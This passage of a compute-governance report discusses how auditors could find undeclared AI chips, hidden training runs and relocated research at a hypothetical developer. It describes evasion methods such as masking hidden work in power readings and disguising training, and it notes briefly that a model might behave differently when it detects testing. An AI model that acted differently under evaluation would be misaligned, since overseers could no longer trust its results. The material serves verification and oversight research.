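Asking Nvidia for its sales to the developer would not be enough, because customers also buy its chips from server builders, such as Dell and Super Micro, and from a wide network of resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The auditor should search the payments of every company in the group to find the sellers. Each delivery should also have a commercial invoice, a transport document, carrier tracking data and a warehouse receipt. Avellar and Grunewald rate such document checks as low in effectiveness when used alone, since people can forge papers or hide a buyer behind other companies.

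A lease that states a site's power capacity can show whether the site has room for more chips than the developer declared. An H100 with its share of the servers and cooling needs about one kilowatt, so a site with 20 megawatts of power and 12,000 declared chips could hold roughly 8,000 more. The developer may have reserved the extra power for growth, and the electricity bills will show whether it has started to use it. Insurance records are less reliable because, although owners have a reason to list expensive equipment, a large company may carry the risk itself. A lack of insurance is therefore only weak evidence that a site has no undeclared chips.

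In the case of Alder Models, sellers might confirm that they delivered 96,000 chips, and a cloud company might confirm that it rented Alder another 9,000. Buyers confirm that Alder resold 2,000, and the manufacturer confirms that Alder returned 1,000 under warranty. That leaves 102,000 chips, but Alder's list has only 100,000. The auditor finds the other 2,000 in sealed crates, stored for use in a new hall. If they had been running all year, they could have performed about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in US laws.

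The count should be in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. If Alder replaced each H100 with a chip twice as fast, its computing capacity would double but its chip count would stay the same.

### Comparing chip-hours with logged jobs

Once the auditor and Alder agree on a list of 100,000 H100s, they can calculate how much work the chips could have done in a year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
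|---|---|---|
| Available chip-hours | 100,000 chips × 8,760 hours | 876 million |
| Chip-hours in the job logs | Sum of all logged jobs | 780 million |
| Unexplained chip-hours | 876 million − 780 million | 96 million, or 11 per cent |
| Operations possible in that time | 96 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 | About 1.4 × 10^26 |

The last row again assumes that each chip reaches 40 per cent of its top speed, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The missing hours could therefore be enough for an entire training run above the 10^26 threshold.

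At this speed, a run of exactly 10^26 operations would take up 7.9 per cent of Alder's capacity. The auditor could rule out such a run by arithmetic alone only if the unexplained share were below that level. If the hidden run reached 50 per cent of top speed, the limit would fall to 6.3 per cent. Larger developers would need more accurate logs for this method to work, and one with a million H100s would have to explain all but 0.8 per cent of its hours.

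The logs must also cover more than successful training runs. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the computing power that a project uses, including what is used to train abandoned versions, create training data and train any larger model that teaches a smaller one. They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which they say left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model that helped teach it. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations.

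Casper and colleagues would let developers exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing illegal images from training data. This exemption may be sensible when deciding whether a law applies, because it avoids discouraging safety work. But exempt jobs still occupy chips, so the auditor's chip-hour account has to include them. Casper and colleagues also want developers to provide an itemised report with a reason for every estimate and exemption, which would be a good basis for that account.

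They also suggest using cost as a cross-check. If Alder buys answers from another company's model to use as training data, it may not know how many operations the answers took, but the invoice will show what it paid. Because Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, the account for a jointly trained model would include both partners' hours.

### Idle time, failures and other innocent explanations

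A gap of 11 per cent isn't suspicious in itself, because chips sit idle between jobs, break down or arrive halfway through the year. Each of these events should leave some evidence outside the job logs.

| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Chips stood idle between jobs | Lower power use at the same hours |
| Chips failed or waited for repair | Repair tickets and warranty returns with matching serial numbers |
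| Chips arrived late | Delivery notes and the dates when engineers first switched them on |
| The chips served customers through a separate system | Request logs and customer bills |
| Engineers ran unlogged hardware tests | Dated test results for the chips concerned |
| Someone deleted or lost the logs | Backups, and network and storage records from the same days |

Replacing broken chips would explain very little of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate Alder would replace 450 chips. If each was out of use for a month, Alder would lose 324,000 chip-hours, a third of one per cent of the gap. One failure can also stop a job that uses thousands of other chips. But even if every failure idled 20,000 chips for two hours, Alder would need more than six failures a day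 to explain the gap of 96 million chip-hours.

The auditor should also look at when and where the missing hours occur. The same gap could come from every chip being idle for about 2.6 hours a day, which would be consistent with ordinary scheduling, or from 20,000 chips being missing from the logs for 200 days, which looks much more like a project.

Power use is a good test of that second pattern, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle draw of roughly 60 to 100 watts for the A100, an older Nvidia chip that can draw about 400 watts under full load, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* If 20,000 chips were idle for 200 days, the site's electricity use should have fallen noticeably.

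The test is much weaker against a developer that tries to deceive the auditor. A chip's electricity use depends on the number of operations and the energy each one takes, and the operator can change the energy per operation. Calculations use less energy when they involve less precise numbers or many zeros. A developer could use these methods to reduce the energy its declared work needs, then use the energy saved for hidden work, so that the total still matched what the auditor expected.

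Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a machine could do without a power reading ruling it out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity for declared work. The worst-case figure was 1.16, an upper limit that assumes several extremes occur together. It can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could still hide at least 0.41 of that capacity. With all the extra restrictions they considered, including letting the auditor rerun the declared work, the upper limit fell to 0.059.

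Even 0.059 is a lot for a large cluster. Applied to 100,000 H100s over a year, that fraction would allow about 1.9 × 10^26 hidden operations. This is only a rough illustration, since Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s, not a whole data centre. But it suggests that an auditor should use electricity readings to check an explanation and should not rely on them to rule out hidden operations in a large cluster.

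### Checking the chips and accounts on the list

The auditor can use several other methods once a chip or cloud account is on the list. These methods differ in what they prove and how much confidential information they reveal.

| Method | What it proves | What it reveals | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by sellers | Who the buyer is and, if the check is thorough, who owns it | Ownership and stated use | In use |
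| Cloud usage records | How much capacity an account received, and when | Size and timing of projects | Billing records in use, capacity audits proposed |
| Serial-number inspection | That the sampled chips are at the site | Size and layout of the cluster | In use for export controls |
| Chip registry | Who holds each registered chip | Size and location of every registered cluster | Proposed, with narrower reporting already in use |
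| Location verification | That a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Little besides its location | Tested |
| Workload classification | Whether activity looks like training, or differs from the declared work | Timing and general type of work | Tested in research |
| Rerunning declared work | That the declared job gives the declared result | Code, data and possibly weights | Proposed |

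A seller's customer check can help the auditor find a hidden owner, but because it happens before the sale, it does not show what the buyer later does with the chips. Cloud records cover the period of use. The developer can authorise its provider to give the auditor a list of all accounts that companies in its group pay for, including the chips, hours and sites each account used. A competitor could learn from this list when a new project began and how big it was, so the auditor may need to inspect it at the provider's office.

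The cloud provider can search only for accounts it connects with the developer. If Dogwood AI, the start-up that tests Alder's model, rents chips in its own name for Alder's use, the provider will list Dogwood as the customer. An auditor looking for those rentals would do better to start with Alder's payments to Dogwood.

Serial numbers let an auditor check a large inventory from a small sample. If 5 per cent of the chips on Alder's list were missing or fake, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. This tests whether the listed chips exist. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor should also pick racks at random in the data centre and check that their chips are on the list.

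A label alone is weak evidence that equipment is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men affiliated with Super Micro of a scheme to smuggle servers to China and leave non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in their place. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. An auditor should therefore check the identity of the staff present and test that the equipment works. The best confirmation comes from a cryptographic key inside each chip, which can prove the chip's identity when it is switched on.

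Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS, the US export-control agency, keep a central registry of chips and their owners. Certain foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Searching a full registry for every company in a group would be one of the few ways an auditor could find chips missing from the developer's list. The search would still miss a chip registered to a company the auditor had not linked to the group.

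Location verification uses the same built-in keys. A trusted server at a known address sends a request that only that chip can respond to correctly, and measures how long the response takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a response within two milliseconds places the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

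The method would be fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald report estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. But the method does not work while chips are in transit or storage. An operator could also delay the answers to obscure a chip's location, use fast private connections to make the chip appear to be elsewhere, or take over one of the trusted servers.

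### Checking what a workload was

A chip may be in the right place and still be doing undeclared work. Hidden training could be logged as customer service, so the auditor may also want to check some of the 780 million hours that Alder has explained.

One approach is to detect training with a classifier that uses readings Nvidia's chips already provide. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests this on 93 training workloads, 40 workloads that run a finished model and 19 unrelated to machine learning. It disguises 59 of the training workloads as something else, which makes the test more relevant to an audit. However, the operator controls the chips that produce the readings. Kimpson and colleagues note that such classifiers are less accurate on disguised work, and that the tamper-resistant monitoring software needed to make the readings trustworthy does not yet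 exist.

Power sensors outside the chip are harder to tamper with, but they can raise false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes five modelled loads that scored as training although they involved none. One consisted of customer requests arriving in regular bursts, which two of the three detection rules scored higher than a real training run whose chips did not work in step.

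The meaning of an alarm also depends on the detector, as *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) shows with tests on an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. One detector compares the chip's electric current with a reference recording, so its alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, it was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while a second detector, which checks for training, correctly raised no alarm. The first detector missed hidden training if the operator had included training in the reference recording.

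An auditor should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask for the job's code, data and output. Rerunning part of the job would give stronger evidence, because the auditor could check whether it produces the declared result. Doing so would also expose the developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer might insist that the auditor rerun a random selection of steps on the developer's premises.

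### Facilities nobody has declared

None of these checks would lead an auditor to a building that appears in no record. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in Iraq. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because its early work focused on inspecting particular facilities. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

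In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten study the problem for international agreements that would limit AI development. They divide enforcement into three sub-problems: preventing violations at monitored facilities, preventing new chips from reaching unmonitored facilities, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They expect the first two to remain manageable even if small amounts of computing power become dangerous, because inspectors can monitor each known chip and only a few companies can make advanced ones. They expect finding hidden capacity to become unmanageable first.

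They conclude that facilities as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. They cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Again assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a facility with 10,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. It would need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 operations.

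| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units, unusual on a small building |
| 1,000 | Nearly 8 years | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 79 years | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container |

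A hidden facility of 100,000 chips could start and finish a frontier training run between two quarterly inspections. One with 10,000 chips would need most of a year, which gives investigators more time to notice it. Smaller facilities would matter mainly for fine-tuning or running a copied model. A developer could also do restricted research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a large run on a monitored one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that reviewers of that run might recognise the method.

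The figure of 10,000 comes largely from one open study of satellite images. Its classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. These misses fit the physical explanation that cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as buildings get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that relying on a single analysis is a limitation, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

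Electricity records are ambiguous even at the larger size. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can have similar loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw as much as 500 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten also try to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster by counting chips. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the other 4.5 million. That million is a very loose upper limit, since nothing suggests that the untraced chips are all in one place. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch's list of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

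Other evidence may help to find a building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using the records of firms that supply specialised data-centre components, along with news reports, social media posts and infrared images. It also proposes checking known data centres for hidden rooms. An underwater or otherwise well-hidden site would be hard to detect with these methods if its operators kept their work secret.

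A company that wants to avoid an audit can rent space in an ordinary data centre under another company's name, which is easier than building a secret one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A satellite image of one of them would not show whose chips were inside, so payment and customer records are likely to be more useful to a private auditor.

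### Training spread over several sites

A developer can also divide a training run between smaller sites. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange large amounts of data after every training step. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes newer methods, such as DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Synchronising every 100 steps instead of every step reduces the communication needed to about a hundredth.

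*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose training sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, sending two bytes for each parameter of a trillion-parameter model would require an average of about 7 gigabits per second, which a commercial fibre connection can carry. The same paper reports that start-ups have trained models across continents with up to 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of that size. It remains unclear whether these methods can keep up with training in one large data centre.

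Spreading a training run across several sites could make it much harder to detect. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would look much more like ordinary commercial buildings than one site with 10,000. Together, they could still reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days, or roughly a year if spreading the work made them 20 per cent less efficient. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the strongest sceptical argument against policies based on computing power is that large training runs may no longer be physically detectable within a decade.

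Spreading the chips out doesn't reduce the number the developer has to buy or rent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips instead of data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* judges that requiring owners to register their clusters would make evasion much more difficult and easier to detect.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several data centres from decentralised training, which can pool many kinds of chips from many owners. Audits are better suited to training across data centres, since one developer usually pays for all the sites. Auditors can also use network records. If a declared cluster regularly exchanges terabytes with an unknown address, the auditor should ask what is at that address.

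A developer can also divide a run by renting from several cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to criminals splitting a cash deposit into amounts too small for a bank to report. Each provider sees only its own part, but an auditor with access to the developer's payments could add them up. The auditor may be better able to notice the pattern than any single provider or a regulator that receives reports only on large customers.

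### What needs a government

A private auditor needs the developer's consent to visit declared sites and inspect payments and logs. The auditor can also ask suppliers for confirmation if the developer authorises them to answer. It can use public sources without permission. Epoch AI found data centres through building permits, company documents and satellite images, and an audit firm could use the same methods to look for sites near a developer's offices or the places where it has contracted for power.

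An auditor has no power to search an unrelated company's building or demand a chip maker's full customer list, and usually can't get other companies' electricity records. US export filings are available to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Census Bureau and customs officials, but not to the public. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could give accredited auditors secure access to these filings. No such accreditation system exists yet, and BIS has limited money and outdated technology.

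A government can compel answers, compare customs data with sales records and obtain search warrants. It can also make a chip registry compulsory, while a private auditor can only ask a client to list its chips. A government has less power abroad. Satellites can photograph another country without its permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and studying electricity use requires help from its utilities. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis, so their conclusions describe what is technically possible and may overstate what inspectors could do in practice.

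### Compute growth and the time to respond

Finding a hidden cluster helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier development but continue to install chips. If the country that is behind secretly resumes, the leading country has to find out and restart before losing its lead. The paper concludes that this becomes harder as the pause continues, even if the gap between the two countries' AI models stays the same.

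Gan assumes that the follower begins six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Computing power doubles every six months, but a country needs four times as much to double its research speed. Learning from the leader's existing work also closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. Under these assumptions, each catch-up takes the follower less time than the last, because it has more chips.

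| Month of the pause when the secret work begins | Months needed to catch up | Minimum monitoring rate, in expected findings per month | Can the agreement last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The last two columns depend on invented values for each country. Mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to a country before monitoring costs. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if the other side does not respond, and 1.0 if the other side discovers it in time. If *p* is the probability of discovery in time, a country gains nothing by cheating when 3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* is no more than 2.5, which requires *p* to be at least 32 per cent.

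As the follower's time to catch up shrinks, inspectors need to work more intensively to keep the same chance of discovery. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to its gain from the agreement, which in Gan's example limits the discovery rate to about 0.056 findings per month. The agreement can then last only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up, and the time needed falls below that in month 18.9.

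This date is sensitive to the assumptions. It moves to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a discovery, and to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan also assumes a planned pause of 36 months, truthful findings and a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. He describes the values as illustrative, not as estimates of real countries. Even when the agreement works in the model, it only makes cheating unattractive, and a country that cheated anyway could still have a 68 per cent chance of success.

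The model is about countries, and a company that hides a cluster from its auditor may have different motives. The model is still relevant to an agreement that relies on yearly audits to count chips, because secret work that starts just after one count could continue for almost 12 months before the next. In Gan's example, a country that begins secret work in month 12 overtakes the leader after 8.61 months. If inspectors discover the work after ten months, they meet a one-year deadline but are too late to stop the country from taking the lead.

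## Finding undeclared work through people, records and models

Counting chips works best for finding large training runs, but much of the research behind a frontier model may need very few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading open models with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents each, few enough to fit in one server. An auditor looking for research that has moved to a small affiliate therefore needs evidence from staff, records and the developer's models.

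### How little computing power research may need

Barnett (2025) made the estimate in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by listing 36 improvements to the main stage of training, all of which appear in Meta's Llama 3, in DeepSeek-V3 or in the earlier models on which these build. For each improvement, he estimated the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and added them up. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. For the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the total was about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight older chips.

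Barnett then calculated how many of these improvements researchers could have developed under various compute limits. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half, and so would a limit of roughly 10^21 total operations. Eight H100s perform 10^21 operations in less than four days at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier.

The estimate counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and early exploration, but researchers with fewer chips might have managed with smaller tests. Barnett did not study reinforcement learning or the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He also found that hardware requirements are growing quickly, and if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. That is still small for a frontier developer. A month on such a cluster would use less than 0.1 per cent of Alder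 Models' yearly capacity.

Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models. Scher cites industry researchers who report this, and a study which found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale. Other ideas need many chips at once even for a short test. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training over many chips, took almost no computation to develop by Barnett's count, but its developers used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

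Suppose Alder Research, the sister company, rents eight H100s for a year to try out training methods for Alder Models. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the rental costs about $175,000, probably less than employing one of the engineers. The 70,000 chip-hours would be less than a thousandth of the 96 million that Alder Models could not explain, so the auditor would never notice them in the totals. But someone still has to test the best method in a frontier model, most likely on Alder Models' own declared cluster. That test may be the auditor's best chance of finding the research, because Alder Models would be using a finished method that was developed elsewhere.

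### Interviews and signed statements

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, most of which governments could use to check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research. An auditor has an easier task, because research at an affiliate is usually legal and the developer only has to disclose it. Several of the mechanisms would also work for a private auditor if the developer consents.

An auditor can look for undeclared work by interviewing researchers. Staff who stayed behind when work moved to a sister company remember things such as a colleague who changed teams or a meeting about results that nobody could find in the logs. The auditor can ask several people separately where a method came from and who first tested it. If 15 of Alder's 300 engineers know about the research at Alder Research, a random sample of 30 engineers has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

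That engineer may still lie, or may honestly think that a sister company's work is irrelevant. An interview can also raise a false alarm if someone repeats a rumour or describes a project that ended before the audit period. Staff may say less if a manager is in the room, and the auditor will find it harder to win their cooperation if the company treats the audit as a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

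Signed statements take less work to collect. Scher proposes that five or more employees from different divisions periodically attest that no prohibited research is active or planned. In an audit, employees could instead sign a list of every outside entity that had done research for the developer's models. Scher cites as a precedent the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their company's financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements.

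The main weakness of attestations is that people can honestly sign a false statement. Only 15 of Alder's 300 engineers know about the relocated work, so a random sample of five would include one of them less than a quarter of the time. The auditor should therefore choose people whose jobs would bring them into contact with it, such as those who approve cloud spending or grant access to the weights. Scher expects attestations to fail against a highly competent adversary, but they may still prompt an uneasy employee to object before signing.

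### Records, code and resident auditors

Researchers usually write down their ideas and results because they need them later. Scher suggests requiring developers to preserve meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs, and to hand over a selection when inspectors ask. Research at an affiliate could leave calendar invitations, shared documents or travel claims in the developer's own files. A cryptographically signed ledger of the code would let inspectors detect later changes, but it would not reveal code that nobody entered. Records can be missing for innocent reasons, such as an automatic deletion rule.

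Code review lets the auditor look for methods with no development history. A method developed inside the company normally leaves failed versions, small tests and arguments between colleagues. One that is added complete, in a single change, may have come from an affiliate, but it may also have come from a published paper or an engineer's previous job, so the auditor needs to ask. A careful developer could hide the origin by adding the method in small steps and running unnecessary experiments alongside it.

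Scher proposes that an AI system do much of this reading and report only findings relevant to compliance. Fewer people would then see the developer's secrets. But the developer might trick the AI reviewer, or the reviewer might miss a method because it does not understand the code well enough. The auditor must also check that it received all the code.

A resident auditor may notice things that no one would put in a file, such as a team that stops attending meetings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. But a resident auditor at Alder Models would see little of what happened at Alder Research, and could mistake an ordinary reorganisation for relocation. Scher thinks preserved records give weaker evidence than a resident auditor, but companies would probably accept them more readily.

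All these methods will change as AI systems do more of the research. An AI agent working at an affiliate has no former colleagues to interview, but it produces prompts, outputs and code. An auditor could search those records on declared machines, and Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people. If the agent ran on undeclared machines, the auditor would have no witnesses to interview and no logs to search.

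### A model that improves more than its training explains

An auditor can also start from the finished model. If its abilities have grown much faster than the auditor would expect from the declared work, some of the work may be missing from the declaration.

In a hypothetical case, Alder Models releases a new model a year after its previous one. The new model scores 62 per cent on a set of programming problems, up from 40, and Alder declares that it used twice as much training compute. In Alder's earlier models, a tenfold increase in compute added about 10 points when the methods stayed the same, so doubling it should add about 3. Barnett cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If Alder's declared research matched that rate, it would add another 5 points. About 14 of the 22 points remain unexplained, a gain that would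 take roughly 25 times more compute with the same methods.

Differences of this size can have legitimate causes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a version of Llama 3.1 with similar or worse performance took 30.8 million hours on better chips. On Alder's scale, that elevenfold difference would be about 10 points. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and an auditor who saw surprisingly low training hours would face the same uncertainty, since the developer might have used good methods or left something out.

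The auditor should first repeat the test with unpublished problems, in case the old ones were in the model's training data, and give both models the same time to reason. If the gain is real, four explanations are worth checking.

| Explanation | Record that would support it | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Supplier invoices, dated data sets, and small models that improve when trained on the new data | The gain may differ in a large model |
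| A purchased model | A licence, a payment, and a training run that starts from the purchased weights | An affiliate may have supplied the weights without payment |
| Distillation from a larger model | Stored answers from that model, and the bills or chip-hours for producing them | The new data may combine answers from several models with human writing |
| Undeclared research | A new method in the training code with no earlier experiments in the developer's logs | The method may come from a published paper |

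Suppose the auditor finds no purchased weights and no stored answers from another model. Invoices show a large new data set, and tests with small models suggest that it explains about 8 of the 14 points. The code also contains a new training method, which an engineer on secondment from Alder Research added in February as a single, finished change. Tests on small models trained with and without the method suggest that it explains another 5 points.

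The engineer tells the auditor that five people at Alder Research developed the method over six months on 64 rented chips, and the cloud invoices match this account. The auditor should add this work to the audit's scope and ask what else the team tried. The figures of 8 and 5 points are approximate, since results from small models often change at full scale.

This kind of test misses research that has not yet improved a model the auditor can examine. It can also give a wrong result if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Scher adds that nobody can yet reliably predict how a given amount of data or computing power will change a model's abilities, so an unexpected gain can only justify further investigation.

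### Methods that need state powers

Several of Scher's mechanisms, such as search warrants and intelligence gathering, are available only to governments. Private auditors also should not run sting operations, such as having undercover investigators offer researchers work on a secret project.

Even governments may hesitate to use such powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which that state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that none has done so. Polygraphs are also a poor choice for an audit because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, although the CIA requires them for its staff.

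### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Whistleblowing also intrudes less on privacy than most alternatives. It is particularly useful for finding work moved to another entity, because someone has to do that work, pay for it or send the weights, and could report it.

California's SB 53 protects all employees who report violations of that law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law gives wider protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may also report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists these incidents, which include a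 loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

Covered employees may take their concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate. The statute does not list private auditors, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). An employee who tells only the auditor may therefore lack the protection that comes with reporting to the Attorney General.

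Applied to the Alder group, the law leaves out many of the people most likely to see relocated work.

| Person | What they might see | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at Alder Models in California | Dangerous experiments missing from the declared list | Yes, if the researcher reports them to someone the law lists |
| Accountant at Alder Models in California | Rent for undeclared chips | Only when reporting a violation of SB 53, which does not require a list of chips |
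| Engineer at Alder Research in California | Tests for Alder Models | Uncertain, because the definition of a covered employee does not mention affiliates |
| Tester at Cedar Testing, a contractor | An unlisted copy of the weights | None as a contractor |
| Engineer abroad | Work at a foreign site | None, unless California law governs the employment contract |

A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators deliberately removed contractors from an earlier version of the bill. Other employment laws might still protect some contractors.

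The Illinois law requires confidential reporting channels and a notice to every employee about their rights, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The law also extends the state's general ban on retaliation against whistleblowers. A Senate amendment to the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, defined a covered employee in nearly the same words as California, again without mentioning contractors. A separate bill, also published by the Assembly, counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks as employees. An audit agreement could use the separate bill's definition and require affiliates and contractors to promise not to retaliate.

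The remedies are also limited. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and lets those who win in court recover their legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law's lack of compensatory and punitive damages. Anonymity may not help much if only five people know about a project, because the company could easily guess who reported it.

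### Paying for information

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The scheme also offers them anonymity and protection against retaliation. Scher reports that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 and presents it as a direct model for AI.

A reward set as a percentage of the penalty works best when penalties are large. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. An SEC-style reward would then be at most $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. Under the FRONTIER Act's proposed maximum of $1 million a day, a 60-day violation could bring a reward of $6 million to $18 million.

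A voluntary audit has no penalties to share, so the companies involved would have to fund a fixed reward. Large payments could also encourage weak or invented claims. The SEC reduces this problem by paying informants only if it collects a penalty.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. The case did not concern relocated work, but it is relevant because auditors depend on employees who feel able to speak to them.

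The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI began looking for a leak after a news article in September about the design of its Astra model. It suspected the three researchers of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood who had helped METR read the logs. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app.

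OpenAI says the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that raising safety concerns played no part in its decision. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also described a breach beyond what the three had disclosed in an open letter. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

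The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave him no details or written explanation. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

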